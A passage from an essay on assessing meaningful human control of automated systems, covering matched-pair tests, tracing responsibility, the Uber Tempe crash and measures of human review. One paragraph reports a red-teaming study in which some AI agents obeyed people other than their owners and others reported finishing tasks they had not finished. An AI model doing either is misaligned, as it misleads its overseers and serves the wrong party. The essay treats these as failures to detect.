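To run the test, the assessor picks one reason from the list, builds two cases that differ only in that reason, puts both through the system and compares the decisions. The assessor repeats this with many different starting cases, and then under unusual conditions. In practice, assessors can make mistakes that correspond to several puzzles about Nozick's theory.

A reason can cause an outcome that would have occurred without it. If a claimant is over the income limit and has also missed a compulsory appointment, lowering her income will not remove the flag, and comparing the two cases will wrongly suggest that the program ignores income. The assessor therefore needs starting cases in which the reason under test decides the outcome.

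Nozick himself raised the case of a grandmother who believes that her grandson is well because she can see him running around. If he had been ill, the family would have kept him at home and told her that he was fine, so she would have believed it either way. Nozick's solution was to hold the method fixed. She knows that he is well because, if he had been ill and she had looked at him, she would have noticed. An assessor also has to hold the method fixed, using the same version of the program, settings and staff instructions for both halves of a pair.

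A test can hold too much fixed. Barrington points out that if we hold the grandmother's method fixed as "watching Grandson zipping around", he has to zip around even when he is ill, and she cannot tell the difference. The equivalent mistake at the office would be to change a claimant's wages in the hypothetical case but leave the employer's report as it was, since no program could detect that change. Typing a new figure straight into the program's income field is the opposite mistake, because it tests only the last step. The program that misread the fruit picker's wages would pass, because its error occurs before that step. The change should enter the case where it would in real life, which here is the employer's report.

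The size of the difference matters too. In another example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Smith, a decent judge of height, sees that Jones, who is six foot ten, is at least six feet tall. It would be odd to deny that Smith knows this, even though Smith might have believed the same of someone half an inch under six feet. Similarly, a car that estimates the distance to a pedestrian can make small errors safely if it leaves enough room. A benefit limit allows no such margin, because a claimant just under it is entitled to the money. Some of the income pairs should therefore have one income just below the limit and the other just above it.

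Other pairs should differ only in something irrelevant, such as the claimant's surname, and the decision should stay the same. These control pairs would expose a program that tossed a coin, because it would change its decision in about half of all pairs, whatever the difference between them. The assessor should also set the pass mark before seeing any results. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven expect it to vary with the setting. For example, a service robot in healthcare should arguably respond better to a person's distress than one in a shop.

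### Fifty pairs at the benefits office

Suppose the benefit rules also require claimants to attend a yearly appointment. The office suspends anyone who misses it without a good reason, such as a hospital stay. An assessor builds 50 pairs of claimants who differ only in income, with one over the limit and the other under it. In another 50 pairs, both claimants missed the appointment but only one was in hospital.

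The program's decision changes in 48 of the 50 income pairs, but in 5 of the 50 hospital pairs. In the other 45, it flags both the person who was in hospital and the person who simply didn't turn up. The program therefore tracks income fairly well but hardly tracks hospital stays. Pooling the results into 53 changes in 100 pairs would hide this difference.

A system that responds to one good reason may not respond to others, so each reason needs its own test pairs. For example, a program that is good at comparing wage reports may have no way to use a hospital letter. Theories of moral responsibility have often assumed, roughly, that a person who can respond to one reason can respond to others. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) argues that psychopathy undermines this assumption, because it suggests that the capacity to react to reasons is not "all of a piece" and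 divides into at least two sub-systems. Even if that is wrong about psychopaths, there is less reason to make the assumption about software than about people.

Even the income result is weaker evidence than it seems. If the assessor drew the starting cases at random from real claims, 48 changes in 50 pairs give a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 86 to 99.5 per cent for the true rate. For hospital stays the interval is about 3 to 22 per cent. These intervals are far apart, so the contrast between the two reasons is secure. But if the pass mark for income was 95 per cent, the assessor cannot yet say that the program meets it. Rare faults are harder still to find, since a fault that affects 1 case in 200 has a 78 per cent chance of not showing up in 50 pairs.

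More pairs would narrow those ranges, but they wouldn't cover reasons the assessor left off the list, or the version of the program the vendor installs next month. They also wouldn't show how many people the hospital fault harms, which depends on how many claimants miss appointments because they are in hospital. The office would have to count those claimants separately.

The assessor should examine the two income pairs that failed at least as closely as the 48 that passed. If both involve a claimant with two employers, the assessor should build another 50 pairs of that kind.

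### What a failed pair can reveal

A failed pair shows that something is wrong but not what. One common cause is that the system follows a *proxy* instead of the reason. A proxy is a feature that usually accompanies the reason, like the snow in the wolf photographs. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven retell a story from the Falklands War in which a British ship's defence system classified an incoming Exocet missile as friendly. Exocets were French, and France was an ally, but Argentina had fired this one. The system had used the type of missile as a proxy for who had launched it, which was what the commanders cared about.

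To detect a proxy, the assessor has to vary it independently of the reason. For the fruit picker, this means building four cases: high and low yearly earnings, each reported as a single total for the season in one case and month by month in another. If the flag changes with the reporting schedule while earnings stay the same, the program is using a proxy. Thinking of the proxy is the difficult part, and the best clues are features that the failed pairs share.

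Sometimes the system has no data about the reason at all. In that case the decision stays the same however large the difference is, and nobody can find a place to enter the missing fact. This could be true even though the decision changed in five of the hospital pairs. In all five, the hospital may have telephoned to cancel and a clerk may have marked the appointment as "rearranged", so that the program responded to the cancellation and not to the hospital stay itself. A claimant who arrived by ambulance, and for whom nobody telephoned, would then lose her payments. If the office does record hospital stays in a form the program can read, and the flags still don't change, the fault is different, because the information is available but doesn't affect the decision.

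A system may also respond to the wrong party. To test for this, the assessor keeps the request the same and changes only who makes it. AI agents are especially prone to this because anyone who can message them can try to instruct them. Baum and colleagues cite a study by Shapira and colleagues, who tried to make working agents misbehave and catalogued eleven kinds of failure. Some agents obeyed people who were not their owners. Others reported finishing tasks they had not finished, so an assessor should check what an agent did rather than rely on its report. At the benefits office, a sign that the system was responding to the wrong party would be a rise in flags after the minister's staff asked for "more flags by spring", with no change in claimants' incomes or the rules.

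Finally, a system may track a reason in ordinary conditions but fail to track it in unusual ones. For instance, pairs that used to produce different decisions may stop doing so when an employer goes bankrupt and files its wage reports late. Simple, clean test cases can miss this failure. Kilov and colleagues found that language models did well on prepackaged moral examples but struggled to pick out the morally relevant features of a noisy context. A realistic hospital pair would therefore put the discharge letter in the middle of a thick file, among old rent statements.

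An alternative is to keep the system away from conditions it cannot handle. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven suggest that a car which cannot interact safely with cyclists and pedestrians might still be under meaningful human control if it had a lane to itself. The assessor then has to test the barrier as well as the car. Similarly, an office could send every claim with a late wage report to a caseworker, but it would need to check that those claims reach one.

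### When every decision is defensible

Matched pairs test one decision at a time, so they miss failures that appear only across many decisions. In Baum and colleagues' example, the professor's secretary agent had a sound reason for each refusal but turned away mostly students. This is *drift*, an indefensible pattern made up of individually defensible acts. Engineers often use the word for a model or its data changing over time, but here the agent may apply the same policy all week.

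Paired requests miss a rule that applies to everyone but turns away one group more often. Suppose 40 people ask for meetings in a week, 20 of them students, and the agent refuses anyone who asks less than a day ahead because the slots have gone by then. Fifteen of the 20 students and 3 of the 20 others ask that late, so the agent refuses them. If a tester sends the same late request once as a student and once as a journalist, the agent refuses both. It would pass any number of such pairs, because it never treats a student differently from anyone else who asks at the same time.

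The forwarded manuscripts in Baum and colleagues' example are another case of drift. Each manuscript was requested by the correspondent, is relevant to the discussion and goes to a fellow researcher, but together the messages breach the professor's standard of confidentiality. An assessor can detect this drift from a running total of forwarded manuscripts, but needs the share of refusals that go to students to detect the drift in the meetings. The assessor therefore needs the list of distal reasons before deciding what to count.

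Baum and colleagues include signs of drift among the conditions that make the agent hand a decision back to the professor, because other checks would not solve the problem. If she checked each action as it happened, she would lose the benefit of having the agent, which handles dozens of items an hour. Longer logs would not help, since a million machine-readable justifications are useless if no human can read them. Weekly totals would reveal the pattern, but only after students had gone without supervision.

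They also suggest trying out draft instructions on a simulated or closed-off copy of the agent. That idea extends to matched pairs in which each case is a whole week. The assessor gives the agent the same 40 requests twice, adding the professor's commitment to mentoring to its instructions the second time, and compares how many students it refuses. If the number falls, the agent can follow the reason and the professor had failed to state it, which Baum and colleagues call a specification failure. If the number stays the same, the system may have failed to turn her instruction into something the agent could use (a translation failure), or the agent may have had a usable instruction and not followed it (a compliance failure). An inspection failure occurs when nobody compares the results with what the professor wanted.

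The secretary agent is a thought experiment, so it doesn't show how common drift is. Drift can also occur without an AI agent. For example, a benefits office might suspend and reinstate a claimant with irregular shifts five times in a year. Each suspension could be correct for her income at the time, and a matched pair would confirm that. Only the year's record would show that she could never plan on a steady payment, and being able to do so is one of her distal reasons.

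### Feeling in control of a car

Asking the people who use a system takes less work than building hundreds of pairs. The driving-simulator study in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* shows how much their answers can differ from what the system does. The study, conducted at Delft University of Technology, compared two ways of sharing the steering of a partly automated car. In *shared control*, the driver and the automation both apply force to the wheel at the same time. In *traded control*, the driver takes over completely by turning the wheel with more than a small force, and the automation gradually returns once the driver has eased off for more than a second.

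The 24 participants, aged 23 to 36, came from the university's student and research community. Each wore a virtual-reality headset and drove 1.4 kilometres of rural road nine times, once manually and four times in each automated mode, in random order. The car kept to 50 kilometres an hour, and the drivers had no pedals. They had to overtake slower vehicles on a road with oncoming traffic. In every automated run, the car steered towards a motorcyclist without warning, as if it had failed to detect the rider, and the driver had to step in to prevent a crash.

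After each run, the drivers rated statements from 1 to 10, including statements about whether they had sufficient control, whether the car understood their intentions and whether they felt responsible. The researchers also measured aspects of the driving, including reaction time, the force on the wheel, how much the driver and the automation steered against each other and how close the car came to hitting the motorcyclist. At the end, the drivers described their experiences in their own words.

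Drivers performed better under shared control on several measures. They reacted sooner to the failure, used less peak force and kept a longer time to collision with the motorcyclist. They also intervened more often. But the researchers identified reactions and interventions differently in the two modes, so some of the difference may come from the measurement. They found no difference in ride smoothness or in how much driver and automation steered against each other. In an exploratory analysis, drivers also rated shared control higher on sufficient control, safety and trust, so perception and behaviour agreed on this broad comparison.

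Despite this overall agreement, the researchers confirmed only one of the 15 links they had predicted between particular ratings and measurements: the more a driver and the automation steered against each other, the less the driver felt understood. Another link was statistically significant, but in the opposite direction to the one predicted. Drivers who reacted later to the failure reported more control, although a late reaction leaves less time to prevent a crash.

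One explanation is that confident drivers became complacent and paid less attention. The researchers argue against this because shared control had both higher control ratings and faster reactions. But their analysis had already adjusted for the difference between the modes, so confident drivers could still have been slower within each mode. The researchers also suggest that a late reaction needs a bigger correction, which makes drivers feel more in control. With 24 drivers and so many comparisons, neither explanation is secure. Every automated run also contained a failure, so the drivers may have learned to expect one, even though the researchers varied where it happened.

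The ratings of being understood are more informative, because we know the automation did not understand the drivers. It followed a path that the researchers had recorded beforehand, and its settings never adapted to the driver. Drivers nonetheless felt more understood when the wheel resisted them less, and the researchers conclude that careful tuning may be enough to produce the feeling. They accept that perceived control does not prove that the conditions for meaningful human control hold. Interviews, such as those with Tesla users that bear on tracing, also record what drivers believe.

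To find out whether the automation tracked the drivers' intentions, the researchers would have had to vary those intentions, for example by asking the same driver to overtake early in one run and late in the next. This automation would have planned the same path both times.

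## Testing whether responsibility traces to a capable person

A system can pass every tracking test even if nobody who builds or runs it understands what it can do, because those tests cover only its behaviour. Tracing requires at least one person who builds or runs the system to understand both the system and their own responsibility for its effects.

### What the person has to understand

Understanding a system does not require reading its code. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite Dan Saxon, a former war crimes prosecutor, who listed what a general should consider before using an autonomous weapon. His considerations include how accurate and powerful the weapon is, whether it can comply with the laws of war in the place where it would be used, whether staff could switch it off at once, and whether an enemy could take over its software. These questions concern the weapon's limits and effects,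 but they are still a lot for one person to weigh, and requiring commanders to weigh them does not mean that they can.

An assessor can check this kind of understanding by asking the person to predict what the system will do. At the benefits office, the assessor could show the manager the 50 hospital pairs from the tracking test. If she expects the program to spare everyone who was in hospital, she is wrong about 45 of the pairs and doesn't understand the program, however much training she has had.

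The other half of the condition concerns how the manager sees her own role. Some researchers argue that people who rely on computers for decisions come to feel less responsible for the consequences. A strict legal duty may not correct this, so the assessor must ask her what she thinks she would have to answer for.

The definition also covers a person who is merely "in the position to understand" these things. Suppose the manager has the program's documentation in a drawer and has never opened it. Read literally, the definition still covers her. This seems right for blame, since she chose not to read the manual and cannot use that as an excuse. But Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also want tracing to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, and having the manual doesn't help her do that unless she reads it. The assessor should therefore record whether she understands the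 program or only could have, because the mere opportunity to understand it may justify blaming her after a failure but gives no reason to rely on her beforehand.

### Following responsibility back to an earlier choice

Responsibility for a drunk driver's crash can be traced back to the driver's choice to drink. If somebody secretly drugged a driver's tea, it can be traced to that person instead. Van den Hoven applied similar reasoning to pilots in 1998. Before a flight, a pilot should check, or have others check, whether the cockpit will let him do what he ought to do. If he could have checked and didn't, he may be responsible for a collision that he later had no way to avoid. Designers also have a duty to make such checks reasonably easy.

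This reasoning works only if the person who acted earlier could have foreseen the harm. The philosopher Manuel Vargas argued in *The Trouble with Tracing* (2005) that people often could not have. In one of his examples, a teenager named Jeff deliberately becomes a jerk because jerks at his school are popular. Decades later, as a manager, he is needlessly cruel to employees he lays off. He seems responsible for the cruelty, but at 15 he could not have foreseen those employees or that job. John Martin Fischer and Neal Tognazzini replied that the harm only has to be foreseeable in general terms, and that Jeff could have foreseen that becoming a jerk would lead him to treat some people badly.

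Whether someone could have foreseen a learning machine's failure depends largely on how generally the failure may be described. Matthias's programmer could not have predicted which hole the vehicle on Mars would fall into, but could have predicted that it would misjudge some ground while learning. If any description will do, though, tracing becomes too easy, because everyone can foresee that software sometimes causes harm. A reasonable standard is that the description must be specific enough to suggest a precaution. "The program may make mistakes" is too general, but "The program cannot read hospital letters, so it will suspend patients who miss appointments" suggests sending those claims to a caseworker.

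Circumstances can also change after the earlier choice. Suppose an engineer wrote the program before the office introduced compulsory appointments. She had no reason to allow for hospital stays, so responsibility for the suspensions does not trace to her. It traces to whoever kept using the program after the rule changed, if that person knew about the problem or could have found out.

### Matching responsibility to ability and authority

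The definition of tracing doesn't explicitly require the person to have any power over the system. Cavalcante Siebert, Lupetti and colleagues (2021), in *Meaningful human control*, made this requirement explicit when they translated tracking and tracing into four properties for designers:

- The system has explicit limits on the morally significant situations in which it may operate, and it stays within them.
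- The people and the AI have compatible representations of the task, the setting and each other's abilities.
- The people have enough ability and authority to act on their responsibility.
- Explicit links connect the AI's actions to the actions of people who are aware of their moral responsibility.

The limits in the first property are the "moral operational design domain" that Kozlovski discusses. The second property fails if, for example, a driver believes the car is steering while the software is set to leave steering to the driver. The other two properties are the most useful for tracing.

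For the third, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues adopt a rule from Frank Flemisch and his co-authors:

responsibility ≤ authority ≤ ability

Under this rule, people should be responsible only for tasks they have the authority to perform, and should have authority only over tasks they are able to perform. Ability includes skill, information, tools and time. For example, a driver may have final authority over an automated car but lack the time to use that authority because the car warns of danger only at the last second. An employer may have the final say over whom to hire but have little real control if a manager simply signs the list that the software produces.

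The rule protects people from having more responsibility than power, but on its own it allows somebody to have great power over a system and no responsibility for it. A company could comply by removing responsibility from everyone. Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues guard against this by adding that whoever exerts more control should carry more responsibility, and that only humans can carry it. An assessor therefore has to check that each responsible person has enough power and that each important power belongs to someone who is responsible for using it.

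The fourth property requires links in both directions between human decisions and their outcomes. The *forward link* holds if people know, when they make a morally significant decision, that they are responsible for it, even though software will carry it out. The *backward link* holds if others can readily trace an outcome back to the human decisions that led to it. A roofer who loses a winter payment, for example, should be able to find out who decided to average incomes over three months. This is stricter than the original tracing condition, as Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues acknowledge, because a suitable person might exist without any record that leads to them. They think the extra demand is necessary because otherwise nobody could check whether tracing holds.

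They regard all four properties as necessary but not sufficient for meaningful human control. Each property is a matter of degree, and they give no general threshold for how much is enough.

### Four checks on one person

These ideas lead to a procedure. The assessor starts with a particular outcome, names a person, and checks four things:

1. Knowledge: the person can predict what the system will do in cases like this one and whom it may harm.
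2. Authority: the person may change the outcome, or stop the system, without needing permission from someone else.
3. Time: the person has long enough to notice the problem, decide and act.
4. Acceptance: the person agrees, before anything goes wrong, that this outcome is theirs to answer for.

If the first person fails a check, the assessor tries another person. The time available depends on the decision. For example, a driver may have two seconds to brake, while the engineer who designed the brakes had months.

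Suppose the benefits office stops a claimant's payments because she missed her appointment while in hospital. Four people might be responsible.

| Person | Knowledge | Authority | Time | Acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor's engineer | Yes | No, the office decides how to use the program | Yes | No, assumes the office checks for hospital stays |
| Caseworker | No, the file contains no hospital letter | Yes, over this flag | No, too many claims to telephone each claimant | Yes |
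| Manager | No, expects the program to spare patients | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Appeals officer | Yes, from letters that claimants send | No | No, sees the claim after payment has stopped | Yes |

No one in the office has all four of the things needed (knowledge, authority, time and acceptance), so tracing fails. Each column still contains at least one "yes", so the office could truthfully tell an auditor that it has all four. The manager lacks only knowledge, which the appeals officer could supply in one email. Until the appeals officer sends it, each of them can reasonably believe that someone else is dealing with the problem.

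One person can meet this standard for a complicated system by relying on specialists for the details, as a pilot relies on mechanics. That person must still know what the specialists' findings mean for the people affected, and be able to act on them. One could object that modern systems are too complicated for any one person to do this, and that a group should be able to meet the standard together. But a group whose members each know a part cannot meet it unless one of them combines what the others know. Combining that knowledge becomes harder in chains with many approvers.

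### The Tempe crash

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe, Arizona, as she pushed a bicycle across a road outside a crosswalk. The car was a Volvo fitted with Uber's experimental driving software, and Rafaela Vasquez sat behind the wheel to supervise it. The most detailed account is *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), by the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), a US agency that investigates accidents without assigning legal fault.

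| Seconds before impact | What the software did | What Vasquez did |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Detected Herzberg and classified her as a vehicle | Had just looked down towards her phone |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | Switched between "vehicle" and "other" | Kept looking down |
| 2.6 | Classified her as a bicycle, outside the car's path | Kept looking down |
| 1.5 | Classified her as "other", partly in the car's lane, and planned to steer around her | Kept looking down |
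| 1.2 | Classified her as a bicycle, fully in the car's path, and began a one-second delay before any emergency braking | Looked up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Ended the delay, sounded an alert and planned to slow down gradually | Was looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengaged when Vasquez took the wheel | Began to steer left |

The car hit Herzberg at 39 miles an hour. Vasquez braked 0.7 seconds later.

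The software detected Herzberg early enough, but never classified her as a pedestrian. Whenever it changed its classification of her, it discarded her earlier positions, so it could not detect that she was walking steadily across the road. Its design also did not account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk.

Uber's engineers had added the one-second delay because they feared that false alarms would make the car brake or swerve violently. During the delay, the software checked the hazard again and the operator could take over, but nothing alerted her that the delay had begun. When it ended, the software would brake hard only if this could avoid a crash altogether. Otherwise it would sound an alert and slow the car gradually, without braking hard to soften the impact. The alert came when the car was about 12 feet from Herzberg.

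#### What the operator could do

Vasquez had completed three weeks of training, which covered the software's limits and pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks. She had driven the route 73 times in automated mode. She could take control at any moment by braking, steering or accelerating, and her job was to watch the road and intervene in emergencies.

She would also have had enough time to respond if she had been watching the road. The NTSB calculated that an attentive driver would have had about two to four seconds to notice Herzberg and start braking. But Vasquez's phone was streaming a television programme throughout the trip, and she spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving on public roads looking down towards the phone, once for 26.5 seconds. She told investigators that she had been using the car's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's data showed no such activity.

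On paper, Vasquez passes all four checks, and she was not powerless. But it is doubtful whether she could do the job for a whole shift. According to research that the NTSB reviewed, people are very poor at monitoring automation for rare failures, and they are more likely to become complacent as the automation improves. A person who can brake within two seconds may still be unable to stay ready to do so for hours while almost nothing happens. Vasquez chose to stream a programme, but some loss of attention was predictable for anyone in that seat.

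#### What the company knew and could do

Uber had several ways to protect people if an operator's attention lapsed. The Volvo had its own automatic emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. The two systems' radars could interfere with each other, and the brakes had no rule for choosing between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its braking system avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to below 10 miles an hour in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so it probably overstates the system's performance. Still, in an independent test on a closed course, a standard car also either avoided a dummy with a bicycle or slowed significantly before hitting it.

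Until the autumn of 2017, each test car carried a second person, who recorded unusual events. Uber then introduced a tablet that made recording easier and gave both jobs to one operator, which let it run more cars. Cameras filmed the operators, but supervisors rarely looked at the recordings. The company knew that operators were breaking its phone policy, because it had caught 18 of them between April 2017 and February 2018. The NTSB found no evidence that anyone had reviewed Vasquez's recordings before the crash.

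Uber could foresee the danger in enough detail to take precautions. Its operators routinely met pedestrians crossing away from crosswalks, and its trainers used moving dummies to prepare operators for this. People at Uber could have predicted that the software would handle such a pedestrian badly while the operator was looking elsewhere, even though nobody there could have predicted Herzberg's death on that night.

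Uber also had the power to reduce the risk, and its later changes show that the decisions were within its control. By December 2018 it had put a second person back in each car, installed cameras that alerted supervisors when operators looked away, removed the braking delay and found a way to keep Volvo's emergency braking on. These changes took nine months, and the company resumed testing at no more than 25 miles an hour, so they do not prove that the old tests could easily have been safe at 45.

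It is much harder to name a person who meets all four checks for those decisions. The NTSB attributed the company's failings to an "inadequate safety culture", but a culture cannot understand a system or accept responsibility for it. The nearest candidate is the head of operations, who also had the duties of safety manager but no experience in safety management. Someone in that position might know about each decision and have the authority to reverse it, without seeing that each one made the company more dependent on one person's attention. If nobody saw this, tracing failed for the design of the tests, though it held for Vasquez's choice to watch her phone.

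### The moral crumple zone

In September 2020 prosecutors charged Vasquez with negligent homicide. In July 2023 she pleaded guilty to the lesser charge of endangerment, and the court sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, according to BusinessLIVE's *Backup driver in Uber self-driving crash pleads guilty* (2023). Uber faced no criminal charges. In March 2019 a county attorney who had reviewed the evidence announced that she saw no basis for holding the company criminally liable. Uber settled with Herzberg's family soon after the crash, according to *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, an Arizona State Law Journal article.

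The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for the role of a human operator who takes the blame when a system they barely controlled fails. The name comes from the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Here, the nearest person absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it. Elish's examples include the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant and the 2009 crash of Air France Flight 447. In both cases, public accounts emphasised the operators' mistakes, although confusing controls or automation had contributed to them.

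The Tempe crash fits this description only partly. *Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels* asks whether anyone in Vasquez's position could reasonably be expected to respond instantly. But she did not need to, since a driver watching the road would have had at least two seconds. She had considerable control and gave it up to watch a television programme, so some blame is fair. The case resembles a moral crumple zone because many people helped create a test that relied on one person's unbroken attention, and only that person went to court. The criminal case could settle only whether Vasquez was guilty, so her conviction does not show that nobody else was responsible.

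An assessor can look for a moral crumple zone before an accident by checking whether a job makes someone responsible for catching failures that people in that job usually miss. Asking the operator whether she accepts the role will not reveal this problem, because she may sincerely accept a role she cannot perform.

### Drivers who accept the role

Many private drivers now supervise automation, usually with much less training than Vasquez had. Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) can steer, brake and control speed on city streets, but TechSpot, a technology news site, points out that the driver remains responsible at all times. Drivers must agree to keep their hands on the wheel and remain responsible for the car before using Autopilot, an older and more limited system.

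For *(Mis-)use of standard Autopilot and Full Self-Driving (FSD) Beta*, Nordhoff, Lee and colleagues (2023) interviewed 103 Tesla users. Some described behaving more like passengers than drivers, and in extreme cases falling asleep at the wheel. Suryana, Nordhoff and colleagues (2025) used the same interviews to assess tracking and tracing in *Meaningful human control of partially automated driving systems*. To avoid translation errors, they excluded four interviews conducted in German, leaving 99.

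For tracking, they compared drivers' descriptions of four safety features with Tesla's specifications, and noted whether the drivers felt safe and trusted the features. Blind-spot monitoring and lane-departure avoidance did best. In more than 80 per cent of the relevant passages, the feature worked as Tesla described and the driver viewed it positively. Emergency braking and collision warnings did less well. No passage described a driver trusting a feature that failed to work as intended.

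To assess tracing, Suryana and colleagues asked whether drivers typically stayed alert and kept their hands on the wheel ("knowledge"), whether they stayed prepared to take corrective action ("capability"), and whether they accepted responsibility for the car ("moral awareness"). They found that tracing depended on how consistently drivers followed the safety rules, how confident they were, and whether they were using Autopilot or Full Self-Driving Beta, the test version of the newer system.

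These results are useful evidence of acceptance, but weaker evidence of knowledge and ability. A driver can keep both hands on the wheel without knowing when the software is likely to fail. A driver who claims to be always prepared may be too slow in an emergency, and only a test could show this. The researchers also recruited mainly through online groups for Tesla enthusiasts, and Tesla had chosen the Beta users partly for their safety scores, so typical drivers may well be less careful.

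Suryana and colleagues chose the driver as the person who should be responsible because Tesla's guidelines assign responsibility to the driver. Their study can therefore show how well drivers perform the role Tesla gave them, but not whether that role is reasonable. They cite research in which people held drivers of partly automated cars disproportionately accountable for collisions, even when the system's limits left the drivers little chance to respond.

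If a driver fails the checks, the assessor should next look for someone at the manufacturer who knows how drivers really behave and has the authority to change the design. Because the interviews have been published, that person can hardly claim that drivers' inattention was unforeseeable.

### When the trail leads to the wrong person or to nobody

An organisation that has to name a responsible person may choose one who can do very little. Suppose the benefits office appoints a "system owner", whose name appears in a public register of government software. She knows the program ignores hospital stays and accepts that this is her concern. But she cannot change the settings, pause the program or spend money on a repair. She can only write to a committee that meets every three months. At the usual monthly rate, the office may have suspended 1,470 claims by the time the committee meets, including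 some from people in hospital.

The assessor can expose this problem by asking what the owner could stop today without anyone's permission. If she could stop nothing, she may be responsible for reporting the fault promptly and clearly, but not for the suspensions that continue after she reports it. Responsibility for those passes to the committee members, and the assessor has to check each of them separately. A member who received her report and could have called an urgent meeting is a better candidate for responsibility than she is.

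The office may have recorded only that "the vendor" decided how the program treats missed appointments, without naming a person. The assessor should ask who at the vendor made the decision, whether that person knew it would affect people's income, and whether they can still change it. If the vendor won't say, responsibility can't be traced to anyone there. It may still trace to a manager at the office, because she chose to use a program whose makers would not explain it. But she passes the knowledge check only if she used other means, such as matched pairs, to find out what the program does.

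The person responsible for a decision may also have left. Suppose the engineer who made it understood its effects and accepted responsibility for it, but resigned two years ago. The system still meets a literal reading of the definition of tracing, which requires a person in the system's "design history" or its use. The engineer may still deserve blame for a careless choice, but she can no longer correct the program, and perhaps nobody who remains knows how it works. Organisations can leave in much the same way. Uber announced the sale of its self-driving unit to another company, Aurora, in 2020, almost three years before Vasquez's guilty plea.

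For a system still in use, the assessor should therefore require someone who meets all four checks now. The assessor can start with whoever made the most recent decision to keep the system running, such as a contract renewal or a software update. That person had a new chance to ask what the program does and to refuse to continue without an answer. If the contract renews automatically, the office could run the program for years without anyone deciding that it should.

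## Measuring whether human review changes outcomes

A caseworker can understand a screening program, have the authority to reverse its flags and accept that she must answer for the result, and still change nothing because she signs whatever it sends her. To find out whether her review matters, an assessor has to compare the outcomes with what the program would have done alone. Four measures help: the time per case, the override rate, the share of errors that reviewers catch, and the reviewers' causal share in the outcome. Any one of them can make a review look more or less useful than it is.

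### Time per case

Five caseworkers at the benefits office each have five hours a month to review flags, which gives them 3 minutes for each of the 500 flags. Reading a file in full takes 20 minutes, so they have time to read at most 75 files, or 15 per cent. An assessor can therefore conclude, without watching anyone work, that at least 425 files are not read in full.

The average doesn't show how the caseworkers divide their time. They might spend 3 minutes on every file, or read 75 properly and sign the other 425 without opening them. Logging the time for each file would distinguish these cases, but a log shows only how long a file was open, not whether anyone read it.

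People's decisions can also change a great deal while the time they spend on them stays the same. *LLMs in social services* (Gosciak, Giannella and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment in which 125 caseworkers from Los Angeles nonprofits were given 45 multiple-choice questions about food-stamp rules. A simulated chatbot suggested answers to 94 of the caseworkers, and the other 31 worked alone. The suggestions strongly affected the answers, but the median time per question was 37 seconds with suggestions and 38 without.

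Time was more informative in an experiment on programmers. For *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues had 36 people each complete six programming tasks with an AI coding agent. In two of the six, the agent's code had a defect that the visible checks did not reveal. Participants averaged 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they fixed this defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they missed it. They must have spent some of the extra time on the repair, so the gap doesn't prove that slower reviewers find more defects.

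Trends may be a better guide than averages. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest looking for review times that fall while approval rates stay constant, or that do not rise when the work gets more complex. A caseworker who spends 3 minutes on both a one-page file and a thick one is probably not reading the thick one.

### Override rate

The office's caseworkers overrode 10 of 500 flags, or 2 per cent. Their review could have been perfect if the other 490 flags were right, but if a fifth of all the flags were wrong, they would have missed at least 90 of the 100 errors.

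*Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) reports that users of the company's coding agent approve 97 per cent of its requests for permission to run a command, but reject 39 per cent of the plans it presents. The difference may arise because people read plans more carefully, or because plans more often need changing. Most of the commands are probably harmless, as Anthropic says, so the high approval rate doesn't prove carelessness.

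The override rate also leaves out anything people do before there is a recommendation to override. Dhanorkar (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, found that software developers set limits for agents in advance, plan with them, monitor them and review the finished work. Digital Watch's *AI agent autonomy rises as users gain trust in Anthropic's Claude Code* reports that experienced users approve fewer individual steps but interrupt the agent more often. At the benefits office, a caseworker who gets a fault in the program corrected changes many outcomes, but her override rate falls as a result.

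If the rate became a target, it would no longer show whether review works. Suppose the manager demands that caseworkers reverse 10 per cent of flags. They could comply by reversing 50 at random. If a fifth of all flags are wrong, this would correct about 10 errors and create about 40 new ones. Mitchell and colleagues warn that measures of review are subject to Goodhart's law, the principle that a measure stops being reliable once people make it a target.

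### Errors caught

To interpret the 2 per cent, the office needs to know how many flags are wrong. An auditor draws 100 of the 500 at random, before any caseworker has seen them, and checks each one thoroughly. Twenty are wrong, which suggests about 100 wrong flags in all. Even if all 10 reversals were correct, the caseworkers caught only about a tenth of the errors.

With a sample of 100, the true number of wrong flags could plausibly be from about 65 to 145, so the caseworkers caught at most between 7 and 15 per cent of them, which is poor even at the top of that range. The timing of the audit also matters, because if the auditor sampled only the 490 flags that survived review, she would learn how many errors remained but not how many the caseworkers had removed.

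The auditor could also let the 20 wrong flags go through the normal review and count how many the caseworkers reverse. At their usual rate they would reverse about two, which is too few for a reliable estimate. She would also have to make sure that the other 18 claimants kept their money. Planting invented cases avoids this risk to claimants. Mitchell and colleagues recommend planting known errors and giving reviewers who miss them a break, a different task or retraining. They also point out that this is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could misuse to judge individual performance.

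The result depends heavily on which errors the assessor plants. Participants in the programming experiment fixed the hidden defect 75 per cent of the time in one task and 8 per cent in another. An office that planted only obvious mistakes, such as a misspelt name, would overestimate how often its caseworkers catch errors. The planted errors should resemble those the audit found. The assessor should also include correct flags, because otherwise a caseworker who reversed everything would get a perfect score.

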